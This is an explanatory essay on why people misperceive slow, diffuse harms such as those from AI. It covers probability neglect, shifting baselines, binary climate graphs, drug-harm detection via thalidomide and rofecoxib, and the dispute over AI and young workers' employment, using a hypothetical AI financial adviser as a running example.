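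People can dread slow, invisible harms, as they do radiation. Peter Sandman and colleagues compared people's reactions to nuclear waste and to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into basements from the ground. People felt far more threatened by nuclear waste than by radon that posed an identical risk, and they were more determined to act. They reacted to the waste in the same way whether the risk was one in 100,000 or one in a million. The team calculated that outrage had about as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Telling people how the risk compared with ordinary background levels only cut this to about 2,000-fold. People can blame whoever put nuclear waste near their town, but nobody is to blame for radon in their basement.

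Ease of recall also makes a hazard vivid. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind the availability heuristic. Sunstein distinguishes it from probability neglect. A traveller who has just seen a plane crash on television may overestimate how common crashes are, whereas one who knows the correct probability and still won't board is neglecting it. In practice it is often hard to tell which has happened. People asked to price flight insurance offered more for a policy against terrorism than for one against all causes, which would include terrorism. They may have overestimated the probability of terrorism, or they may have reacted to the word without considering probability at all.

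Ease of recall can also make people worry too little. After an earthquake, more households buy earthquake insurance, and then the number insured falls steadily as memories fade. People on flood plains are far less likely to insure if there has been no recent flood. Someone who faces a 1% chance of a flood each year has an 82% chance of seeing none in 20 years. People who learn about a rare risk only from experience will often give it too little weight, because most of them have never seen it happen. The dangers they can recall depend heavily on what the news shows them.

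After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although flying remained safer, and fatal crashes rose. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer drew attention to this switch, which is the best-known example of fear overriding probability. *Perception of Risk and Terrorism-Related Behavior Change* estimates that there were 2,170 additional deaths on the road.

Any such figure is uncertain because tens of thousands of Americans die on the roads every year, and the estimate depends on how many would have died without the attacks. Even if the excess is right, some of the people who died may never have intended to fly, since frightened or distracted people may drive worse. Not everyone who gave up flying did so out of fear. Sunstein and Zeckhauser suggest that airport security checks may also push people onto the roads. To show that dread caused the deaths, a researcher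 would need to find them on the routes where people had replaced flights with long drives. The extra deaths are also a statistical harm, and they caused far less alarm than the attacks did.

### Is it a mistake to dwell on the worst case?

Sunstein treats probability neglect as a failure of reasoning, but some researchers think that much of it makes sense. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu point out that people have time to imagine only a few possible outcomes. Suppose that riding a motorcycle without a helmet carries a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster, and that the disaster is a billion times larger than any other gain or loss at stake. The expected loss from the disaster is still a thousand times larger than any other gain or loss, so the ride is a bad idea. But a rider who imagined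 outcomes only as often as they occur would have to imagine almost 700,000 of them to have an even chance of thinking of the disaster. With time to imagine only a few, he would nearly always take the ride.

Lieder and colleagues argue that it is better to imagine extreme outcomes more often than they happen and then discount them to compensate. The most efficient rate for imagining each outcome is proportional to its probability multiplied by the distance between its value and the average value of the choice. That product is about 1,000 for both the disaster (one millionth times about a billion) and an uneventful ride (nearly one times about 1,000), so the rider should spend half his imagined rides on the disaster. If he imagined one ride of each kind and discounted them correctly, he would correctly estimate an average loss of 1,000 units.

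The same formula gives one half for any gamble with only two possible outcomes, whatever their probabilities. On this account, people who think efficiently should picture the electric shock as often when its chance is 1% as when it is 99%. If fear depends on the picture, it will be equally strong in both cases, and probability will matter only when people adjust for it afterwards. But the formula also gives one half for the $20 penalty, so it does not explain why people took probability into account with money and barely did so with shocks. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov's explanation could account for this difference, because discounting a sum of money is simple arithmetic.

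Other researchers defend people's greater fear of sudden disasters. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* compares a hazard that kills 100 people at once with one that kills ten people a year for ten years. People react much more strongly to the sudden hazard. Many psychologists regard this as a bias because the death tolls are equal, but the sudden hazard takes away more years of life. If all 100 people die at the start of the first year, the population has lost 1,000 years of life by the end of the tenth. If ten people die at the start of each year, it has lost 550. This justifies some extra fear of the sudden hazard, but not terror of one hazard and indifference to the other, because the difference is less than twofold over the decade and the ratio shrinks when losses are counted over a longer period.

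Sunstein limits his criticism to cases where people can know the probability. When nobody can assign one, he allows that people might do well to choose the option whose worst case is least bad.

### The adviser and the catastrophe

The AI adviser's harm has few of the qualities that frighten people. Across all users the harm is certain, but each user's added risk is only one in 10,000 a year. For someone who consults the adviser once a day, each conversation adds a risk of about one in 3.65 million, close to the level at which 90% of people said they would leave their seat belts off. Users choose the product, and the ruin it causes looks like any other financial ruin. A user who imagined the worst case would not learn much either, because ruinous debt is almost as likely without the adviser.

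Many users will also like the adviser, which could make its risks seem smaller than they are. People tend to judge a technology as less risky when they think it is more beneficial. Finucane and colleagues reported this in 2000, and *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* repeated the experiment and found the same strong relationship.

Even users who learned about the danger might not pay much to remove it. People will pay far more to eliminate a risk than to reduce it by the same amount, and withdrawing the adviser would only slightly reduce a risk of ruin that users face anyway. The $20 a year assumed in the earlier calculation may therefore be too high. Users might value the change more if it were described as completely removing the danger the adviser adds.

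Sunstein recommends that governments describe the worst case and leave out the statistics when they want more public concern about a real danger. A campaigner against the adviser could do the same by describing a family that lost its home and blaming the company, as people blame whoever dumps nuclear waste. But the campaigner would need a family that the adviser had actually ruined, and nobody can tell which families those are.

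An AI catastrophe that killed millions of people would have nearly every quality of a dread risk. *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'* describes dread risks as harms that people see as involuntary, uncontrollable, lethal or unfair, especially when they strike many people at once. If Sunstein's bolder claim is right, people who can picture such a catastrophe will fear it about as much at a stated probability of 1% as at 10% or 50%. A company that convinced them it had cut the risk tenfold would then do little to calm them, and might alarm them more, because discussing an unlikely danger can increase concern even when most of what people hear is reassuring.

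Probability neglect may already affect attitudes to self-driving cars. *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* cites it as part of the reason people worry about dilemmas that a car would rarely face.

Polls on AI catastrophe can partly test this prediction, which applies only to people who think such a catastrophe is possible. Someone who puts its probability below their threshold will treat the risk as zero and feel no fear, so persuading that person that it could happen at all should matter more than any later argument about how likely it is. It also isn't clear that people who fear it at any stated probability would be making the mistake Sunstein describes, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of one, and he thinks attention to the worst case may be reasonable in that situation.

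## Why do people fail to notice a slow trend they are living through?

A harm that nobody feared in advance could still alarm people if they saw it getting worse around them. Real frogs do not sit in slowly heated water until it boils, although that is the usual image for people's failure to notice a slow trend. *Heat-Induced Hatching*, a paper on how frogs respond to heat, reports that well-hydrated young bullfrogs leave at a temperature that does not depend on how quickly they warm up. There is better evidence about people, mostly from research on climate change, where scientists can measure a slow trend and compare it with what people notice.

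### People judge the weather by recent years

People judge whether something is unusual by comparing it with what they regard as normal. If their idea of normal moves along with a trend, they compare the present only with recent years and do not see how far the trend has gone. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this "shifting baseline syndrome" in 1995. It could happen over decades, as people who remember older conditions die and younger people who never knew them take their place. But *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) found that people's idea of normal weather changes within a few years.

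The researchers collected 2.18 billion posts that 12.8 million Twitter users in the continental United States published between March 2014 and November 2016, and used a word list to pick out those about weather. They then compared each county's temperature in each week with its 1981–1990 average for that week. Because some places and seasons had warmed more than others since then, the researchers could test whether people reacted differently to the same departure from the old average if they had experienced it often in recent years. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users in each county.

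Moore and colleagues found that people posted more about weather that was unusual for the place and time of year, but stopped doing so if it kept recurring. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week colder than the old average drew extra comment at first, but none once the county had been through more than five years of such weeks. People's reactions depended on the weather two to eight years earlier, and most on the weather two to four years earlier. Unusual heat stopped drawing comment even sooner, though they estimated this less precisely and found a clear effect only in humid conditions.

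People might have stopped commenting because they had adapted, for example by buying warmer coats or air conditioners. To check, the researchers measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made those posts gloomier, even after five to ten years of exposure. The wording of posts is a crude measure of suffering, but this suggests that people were still affected by the conditions after they stopped talking about them.

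A baseline that moves with recent years hides a slow trend. Suppose a town warms by 0.04°C a year and its residents compare each year with the average of the years from two to eight years earlier. That average equals the temperature five years ago, so each year seems 0.2°C warmer than normal, even after 75 years, when the town has warmed by 3°C. People with such a baseline react to the speed of a change, not its total size. If the warming stopped, the weather would seem entirely normal again within eight years.

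Moore and colleagues extended this calculation using climate projections for a high-emissions future. Temperatures in the United States rose a great deal over the century relative to 1981–2010, but they were only slightly above normal relative to the moving baseline, and in 26% of years they were cooler than people would expect. They based the moving baseline on cold weeks because those gave the more precise estimate and the slower adjustment, so the projection may understate how quickly people would get used to heat.

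The study is limited because people may notice warm weather without posting about it, and those who post on Twitter are not typical of the public. News organisations sent less than 5% of the posts, but their coverage may influence what everyone else chooses to mention. Moore and colleagues studied only average temperatures, and they expect that people may not get used to storms, floods and wildfires in the same way. Still, the moving baseline seems to affect people's opinions as well as what they post. In a simple, preliminary comparison of counties, belief in climate change was related to how warm recent weather had been relative to the moving baseline, even after the researchers allowed for total warming since the 1980s.

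The same arithmetic applies to the AI adviser if its effect builds up over a decade. By the tenth year, the debt counsellor's idea of a normal year would have risen from 20 cases to 20.1, so with 20.2 cases, half of an already tiny increase would seem normal. A harm that arrived within a year or two, as some harms from AI may, would stand out more.

### The lake that stopped freezing

People who miss a gradual trend might notice it if it were presented differently. Grace Liu, then an undergraduate at Princeton University, wanted to know how climate change had affected her town, which had escaped dramatic floods and wildfires. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' account of the project, reports that Lake Carnegie had not frozen over for several winters in a row and that long-term residents talked about the loss of skating and hockey. Because a lake either freezes or doesn't, Liu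 and her colleagues wondered whether this change was easier to see than a slow rise in temperature.

In the main experiment of *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues recruited 799 Americans online and analysed the answers of 766. Everyone read about a fictional town where people skate on the lake in winter. Half then saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a graph showing whether the lake froze in each of those years. The researchers made the graphs in 18 pairs, and within each pair temperature and freezing had the same correlation with the year. They designed the trends to be gradual, with no sudden jump. Participants then rated, from 1 to 10, how much climate change had affected the town and how much its temperature and the freezing of its lake had changed.

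The researchers later repeated the test with records from five real lakes and 235 participants. These were the average ratings in both experiments.

| Rating (1 to 10) | Townsville, saw temperatures | Townsville, saw freezing | Real lakes, saw temperatures | Real lakes, saw freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of climate change | 6.6 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Change in temperature | 6.6 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
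| Change in how often the lake froze | 6.4 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 8.0 |

People who saw only whether the lake froze thought the temperature had changed more than people who saw the temperatures themselves. The published version of *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) reports a gap of 0.40 standard deviations in the first rating for Townsville (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the freezing group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The effect is modest, but it is about four times as large as the average that Lee and Feeley found for identifying a victim, before any correction for publication bias.

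The result held in a repeat with 440 people. It also held with 301 others who saw a trend line drawn through the temperatures, so people in the temperature group were not just failing to see that the graph went up. The test with real lakes is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the five lakes whose freezing showed the strongest trends. They used the temperature records as they were and did not describe matching them as they had for Townsville, so some of the gap may come from a stronger trend in the freezing records.

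Freezing might also matter to people for reasons other than the shape of the graph, such as whether they can skate. To test this, Liu and colleagues showed 200 people graphs of yes-or-no data and labelled the two outcomes either "Froze" and "Did not freeze" or "Above 29°F" and "Below 29°F". The labels about ice accounted for part of the effect when the trend was faint, but people gave similar ratings with either set of labels when the trend was clear.

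### Why a gradual change can look like a break

The researchers suspected that people who saw the freezing graph were seeing a sudden shift that was not there. They tested this by showing another 392 people either the temperature graph or the freezing graph, with half seeing each. Asked whether the data contained a changepoint, 73% of the freezing group said yes, compared with 56% of the temperature group. The freezing group also agreed more closely on the year of the shift. Across both groups, people who saw a changepoint rated the effect of climate change at 7.65 on average, compared with 6.7 for people who saw none or were unsure.

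The question may have made the illusion seem more common than it was. It defined a changepoint as "any point which has a pronounced deviation from the typical pattern", which would include a single odd winter. Some people who said yes may have noticed an unusual year without believing that the climate had shifted permanently.

The illusion also explains less of the effect than the paper's emphasis suggests. In this experiment, the average ratings were about 7.7 in the freezing group and 6.9 in the temperature group, a gap of 0.77 before rounding. People who saw a break rated the effect of climate change higher than those who didn't, by 1.0 point in the freezing group and 0.7 points in the temperature group. The share of people who saw a break differed by 17 percentage points between the two groups. Even if seeing a break caused all of the difference in ratings within each group, it would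 account for only 0.11 to 0.17 points of the gap between the groups, or 15% to 22%. Liu and colleagues do suggest other causes, such as that a graph with only two levels takes less effort to read.

They explain the illusion with a mathematical model of someone who looks at a series of winters and works out where a break is most likely to have occurred. For yes-or-no data it uses this rule:

P(break after winter i, given the data) ∝ P(break after winter i) × P(winters 1 to i, given rate θ₁) × P(winters i+1 to N, given rate θ₂)

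The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", N is the number of winters, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the chances of freezing before and after the break. The first term on the right is how likely a break in that year seemed beforehand, which the researchers made equal for every year. The other two terms measure how well θ₁ fits the winters before the break and θ₂ fits the winters after it. The most probable break year is the one where these two fits are best overall.

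Suppose a lake froze in nine of ten early winters and four of ten late ones. If the chance of freezing never changed, the best estimate of it is 13 in 20, or 65%, and the probability of this exact run of winters is 0.65¹³ × 0.35⁷, or about 2.4 in a million. If the chance was 90% in the early winters and 40% in the late ones, the probability is 0.9⁹ × 0.1 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶, or about 46 in a million. Two rates therefore fit about 19 times better than one. This overstates the evidence for a change, because two rates chosen to match the data will always fit at least as well as one. An analyst who instead averaged over every possible rate would still favour a change by about six to one.

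A third possibility, besides no change and a sudden change, is that the lake froze steadily less often. Suppose it froze in five winters of the first five-year period, four of the second, three of the third and one of the fourth. That is still nine frozen winters in the first ten years and four in the last ten.

| History of the lake | Chance of freezing | Fit compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
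| No change | 65% throughout | 1 |
| Sudden break halfway | 90%, then 40% | 19 |
| Steady decline | 95%, 75%, 55%, then 35% | 54 |

The steady decline takes only two numbers to describe, a starting rate and the size of each fall, and it fits nearly three times better than the break, so someone who thought of it would prefer it. But the model of Liu and colleagues compares breaks in different years and has no term for a steady decline. It therefore explains where people would place a break if they were already looking for one, but doesn't fully explain why they look for one.

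The model helps explain why temperatures mislead people less often. Winter temperatures vary a good deal from year to year, so a slightly warmer run of winters can fit within the model as ordinary variation. Liu and colleagues checked this by setting the model's variance, a measure of year-to-year scatter, 2.6 times smaller than the real one. The model then picked out particular years as breaks much more sharply. Mathematically, cutting the variance by that factor turns odds of three to one in favour of a break into odds of about 17 to one. Freezing records have no equivalent scatter, because each winter the lake either freezes or doesn't. Across 30 pairs of simulated records, the same model gave a more concentrated answer for freezing than for temperature.

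### Thresholds as a way to show a trend

In *Informing the Boiling Frog*, Liu and colleagues propose that "we should define a clear threshold for unacceptable conditions" instead of warning people that conditions are gradually getting worse. They suggest that journalists and officials report the disappearance of white Christmases, or summers in which wildfire smoke stops people doing things outdoors.

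A threshold can make a trend look more sudden than it is when conditions are close to the threshold, and hide the trend completely when they are far from it. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the average winter temperature is below 29°F, and winters typically vary by about 3°F either side of their long-run average. If that average rises from 25°F to 27°F, the lake goes from freezing in 91% of winters to freezing in 75%. In a colder town where the average rises from 15°F to 17°F, the lake would still freeze every winter, and residents watching it would see no change.

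Rachit Dubey, a member of Liu's team, defended its approach to Grist, an environmental news outlet, saying, "We are not hoodwinking people." The team also notes in the published abstract that the freezing and temperature data reflect equivalent trends and that it did not select favourable data, which answers the charge of cherry-picking. Still, many people who read an accurate graph correctly concluded that the town was warming but were wrong about how, believing in an event that had not happened.

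Residents who wrongly believe that their lake suddenly stopped freezing in 1985 may blame something that happened that year, such as the opening of a new power station. They will also be puzzled when the lake freezes again. If the chance of freezing is still 40% each winter, there is a 78% chance that the lake will freeze at least once in the next three winters, and someone who wants to deny the trend can then point to the ice. Lewandowsky and Whitmarsh (2018), in *Climate communication for biologists*, recall that Senator James Inhofe brought a snowball into the United States Senate in February 2015 in an apparent attempt to disprove global warming. They think a picture is a fair illustration if it captures a long-term trend, as photographs of a retreating glacier do, and misleading if it shows only a moment, such as a dead crop. By that standard, a complete record of the lake's winters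 is a fair illustration, unlike a photograph of one winter without ice.

There is some evidence on how people respond to weather records, which are thresholds they meet in daily life. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* analyses a survey in which 1,605 people compared the weather of 2022 with that of earlier years. People who had been through more record-breaking days thought that excessive daytime heat had been worse, but each extra day moved their answer by only 0.008 points on a five-point scale. Record days had no significant effect on belief in climate change. People did notice when the weather broke records, but this did little to change their view of the larger trend.

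The lake experiments measured something even further from public alarm. Participants earned 40 cents for about two minutes' work and rated their concern about a town that, in the main experiment, was fictional. No one had to give up skating or decide whether to support a tax. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether such graphs lead people to act.

Participants also saw eighty winters at once, whereas people who live beside a lake see one at a time. The findings of Moore and colleagues suggest that after eight years without ice, its absence will seem normal to them. Liu and colleagues suggest that people might get used to an abrupt loss more slowly than a gradual one, but they did not test this. The Princeton residents who still missed the ice are slight evidence for this idea, but they were long-term residents whom a researcher had asked about the lake, and they may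 have been unusually attached to it.

For the AI adviser, a useful threshold would have to be something people care about, not a round number in a table. Suppose a million households usually fall into ruinous debt each year, and the adviser raises that total by 1,000 every year. If nothing else changes, a national fund that can help 1,005,000 households a year has enough money for five years and runs out in the sixth. Reporters could photograph the families it turned away. But few people would think of the adviser, which had been adding cases at the same pace all along, and many would blame whatever had changed in the sixth year, such as the fund's new director.

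### When a problem becomes rarer

People's standards can also drift in the other direction. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range stayed at 50%. For others, it fell after the first 200 dots and eventually reached 6%. As blue dots became rare, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

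As blue dots became rare, students began to see purple dots as blue, even when they had been warned that blue dots would become less common. Telling them to be consistent and offering $10 to each of the five most consistent people did not stop this either. The same thing happened with more complicated judgements. When threatening faces became rare, students began to see neutral faces as threatening. In another study, people playing the part of an ethics committee read 240 research proposals. As unethical proposals became rare, they began to reject ambiguous ones that they would have accepted earlier.

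If the same thing happens outside the laboratory, people may not notice when a problem shrinks, because they start counting milder cases as serious ones become rare. Levari and colleagues suggest that this is one reason most people think the world is getting worse despite great progress against poverty and infant mortality. Public concern about a harm from AI could likewise stay high after companies had greatly reduced it.

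A growing harm should have the opposite effect. When Levari and colleagues raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50% in another experiment, students became less likely to call an ambiguous dot blue. By analogy, people surrounded by a growing number of ruined households might come to reserve the word "ruin" for the worst cases. This would add to the effect of a shifting baseline, because people would compare the present with a worse past and also count fewer present cases. The adviser adds too few cases to cause this change in judgment, which would matter more for a harm that went from rare to common, as the blue dots did.

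These experiments were small, most with between 21 and 91 Harvard students, and later research suggests that the result depends on whether people learn if their answers are right. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people spot cancerous blood cells, notes that people usually become more reluctant to say they have found something when it is rare, the reverse of what happened with the dots. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports a large online experiment in which volunteers judged pictures of skin lesions. When diseased lesions were rare and volunteers received feedback, they became more reluctant to call a lesion diseased. Without feedback they became slightly more willing to, but the difference was not statistically significant.

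Most people who worry about a harm from AI get no such feedback. A user who suspects that the adviser gave a neighbour bad advice will rarely find out whether it did. Staff who check the adviser's answers against the facts do find out, but if bad answers are rare, the experiments with medical images suggest that these staff will become more likely to miss one.

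## When is a harm hard to detect whatever people feel about it?

People who judged the present against a fixed past and cared equally about every victim would still miss some harms. A debt counsellor who expects 20 cases in a normal year and 20.2 when an AI adviser is in use could hardly notice the rise, because chance alone typically moves her yearly count up or down by four or five. Paying closer attention would not help. Even if she knew the normal rate exactly, she would need about 3,900 years of records to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

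### Relative risk, attributable fraction and signature

Whether a harm is detectable depends largely on how common the same injury is from other causes. Epidemiologists use the relative risk, which is the risk among people exposed to something divided by the risk among similar people who were not. The adviser raises the yearly risk of ruinous debt from 1.00% to 1.01%, so its relative risk is 1.01.

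The attributable fraction is the share of cases among exposed people that would not have happened without the exposure:

attributable fraction = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

The adviser's attributable fraction is 0.01 ÷ 1.01, or just under 1%, so any one ruined user has only about a one-in-a-hundred chance of having been ruined by it. A relative risk of 2 gives an attributable fraction of one half, and a relative risk of 10 gives nine-tenths. The formula assumes that the exposure never protects anyone. If the adviser ruined 30,000 users and saved 20,000 others from ruin, it would have caused about 3% of cases, but the formula would still give about 1%.

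Some harms have a signature, a feature that points to their cause. For example, the injury may almost never occur without the exposure. The risk without the exposure is then close to zero, so the relative risk is very high and the attributable fraction is nearly 100%. A doctor who sees a few such injuries in a year can tell without statistics that something new is causing them.

### Thalidomide and rofecoxib

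The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Some of their babies had phocomelia, a malformation in which the hands or feet grow close to the trunk because the limbs are very short or missing. The condition is so rare that most obstetricians would never expect to see a case. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, asked the mothers of affected babies what they had taken. In November 1961 he warned the company, which withdrew the drug in West Germany within two weeks.

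The following month *The Lancet* printed a letter from William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney. He wrote that about 1.5% of babies have congenital abnormalities, but that he was finding multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. On those figures the relative risk is at least 13. The letter was a few sentences long and reported no trial.

By the usual rough estimate, thalidomide injured 10,000 babies worldwide. Phocomelia, the distinctive limb malformation it caused, showed doctors that something was wrong but did not identify the drug, so they took four years to find the cause. Thalidomide also caused miscarriages, but nobody knows how many, because miscarriages are common and these looked like any others.

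Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks, but doctors could not see this in their own patients. American regulators approved the drug in May 1999 for pain, including arthritis pain. Many people with arthritis are old enough to have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking rofecoxib had no reason to suspect the drug.

A trial that Merck published in 2000 gave the first strong hint that rofecoxib might cause heart attacks. Among about 8,000 patients, 0.4% of those taking rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the patients who took it. The trial could not rule this out because none of its patients took a placebo.

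The harm from rofecoxib showed up in a trial testing whether the drug prevented bowel polyps. Of the trial's 2,586 patients, 46 on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo. The yearly rates were 1.50 events per 100 patients on the drug and 0.78 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92. Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004. The drug had probably caused about 48% of the events among patients taking it, or 22 of the 46, but nobody could tell which ones.

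In 2005 David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration and his colleagues estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is uncertain because it applies risks from trials to everyone who took the drug, but even the lower figure is almost nine times the usual estimate of how many babies thalidomide harmed. Without the trials and large databases of medical records, doctors might have mistaken those cases for ordinary heart disease.

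### How large a trial would the adviser need?

Statisticians can work out how many people a trial needs before it starts. If p₀ is the risk without the exposure and p₁ the risk with it, the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, the usual standard for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of reaching that standard if the harm is real. For the adviser, the numerator is about 0.156. The difference between the two risks is 0.0001, and dividing the numerator by its square, 0.00000001, gives about 15.6 million people in each group.

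| Harm | Risk without it | Risk with it | Relative risk | Attributable fraction | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, on McBride's figures | 1.5% | 20% | 13 | 92.5% | 40 |
| Rofecoxib, per year | 0.78% | 1.50% | 1.92 | 48% | 3,400 |
| AI adviser, per year | 1.00% | 1.01% | 1.01 | 1% | 15.6 million |

The table understates how easy thalidomide was to detect, since McBride's 1.5% covers all congenital abnormalities. If he had counted only phocomelia, the risk without the drug would have been close to zero.

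No drug company could run a trial of 31.2 million people. The company that makes the adviser has 100 million users and could, in principle, withhold it from some of them at random for a year. But it would have to give up millions of customers for that year, then match the users in both groups to court or credit records to find out who had fallen into ruinous debt.

A smaller trial could be falsely reassuring. With a million people in each group, far more than in almost any drug trial, the chance of a statistically significant result would be about 11%. The company could then truthfully announce that a trial of two million people had found no significant increase in ruinous debt, even though the adviser kept ruining 10,000 households a year.

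### Why counting every case might not help

A national register of ruinous debt would avoid the problem of sample size. If a million cases a year are normal, chance moves the total by about 1,000, so an extra 10,000 would stand out clearly if nothing else had changed.

But household debt also depends on interest rates, rents and unemployment, which do change, and a 2% change in the underlying rate adds or removes 20,000 cases. If the economy improved and the underlying rate fell by 2%, the total would drop to about 990,000 despite the adviser, which might even get some of the credit. If the rate rose by 2%, the total would reach about 1,030,000, and economists would reasonably look to the economy for an explanation. A larger register would not fix this, because the difficulty no longer comes from chance.

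Comparing users with non-users in the same year removes the year-to-year swing, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Suppose losing a job makes ruin five times as likely, and 10.35% of users have lost one, compared with 10% of non-users, perhaps because people with money troubles look for advice. Users would then be 1.01 times as likely to be ruined as non-users, even if the adviser were harmless. A researcher who knew about the lost jobs could adjust for them, but would need to measure them very precisely.

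In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues defended the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer against critics who had suggested that a hidden trait might lead people both to smoke and to develop the disease. They pointed out that if smokers have nine times the risk, a trait that fully explained it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, and nobody had found one. But if the relative risk is 1.01, a trait only slightly more common among users could explain it.

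Records of the adviser's conversations might help with some individual cases, because they would show what it told a user who then borrowed too much. But they would rarely reveal what that user would have done without the adviser.

### The dispute over young workers

Economists now face a version of this problem with a real and much larger gap. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used the payroll company ADP's records, which cover 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a large language model could help with and split them into fifths. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than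 if it had grown at the same rate as in the others, up from 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Many recent graduates say that AI has made it harder to find a job, but this harm is hard to trace to AI because young people struggled to find work long before chatbots. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer of them, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that more young people were losing jobs they already had. Someone who is laid off can ask the employer why, but an applicant who receives no offer cannot know whether there would have been a vacancy without AI.

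The researchers do not claim to have measured AI's effect. When discussing whether AI is the cause, they write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary for general readers, "We cannot yet answer that question definitively." Their paper tests several rival explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed. The ranges below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

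| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 10.8 to 25.0 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 9.8 to 25.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 6.2 to 24.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | −1.3 to 19.5 |
| All three | 8.0 | −3.2 to 19.2 |

Rising interest rates are an obvious possible cause of the gap because they began in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, called the diagnosis in an earlier version of the Stanford paper flawed. Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, but the measure used dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affect office work.

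Adjusting for education cuts the gap by about half, but it is unclear which figure better reflects AI's effect. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, so the larger figure may include a problem with schooling that AI didn't cause. But language models may also be replacing the knowledge that colleges teach, and adjusting for education would then remove part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

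The gap's history also has more than one possible explanation. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points, and 13 of those could be a return to normal. The other 17 are harder to explain that way, because the decline continued for more than three years after the exposed occupations had returned to their old position.

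The gap also looks much smaller in the Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show gaps of more than 20 points, but disagree sharply on education, health and public administration. Changes in how the bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. Young people may also have moved to employers outside the payroll sample, in which case the payroll data overstate the harm.

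### Remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that much of the blame belongs to working from home. Juniors need supervision and learn from the people around them, and both are harder at a distance, so employers with remote staff have reason to prefer experienced people. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

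The AI and remote-work explanations are hard to separate because they apply to mostly the same jobs. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for exposure to both, and electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.77 across occupations.

When Lambert and Schindler considered only AI, the junior share of new hires fell by an extra 1.59 percentage points from 2023 in occupations one standard deviation more exposed than average. When they considered only remote work, the figure was 1.88. When they analysed both together, the figure fell to 1.57 for remote work and 0.45 for AI. They grouped hiring records by firm and broad occupation, and got a similar result when they grouped them by state and detailed occupation. Employers that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also shifted away from juniors afterwards. Even so, Lambert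 and Schindler say they have not ruled out strong effects of AI, and that their findings concern only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming finds the timing persuasive. He points to a chart showing that the junior share of hires was already about five points below its 2019 level on the day ChatGPT came out. AI chatbots cannot explain that part of the fall, though they could still explain what happened later.

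Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could with the payroll records and found that exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of hiring. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements. The two teams also define juniors differently, Brynjolfsson and colleagues by age, and Lambert and Schindler by the position and the worker's history.

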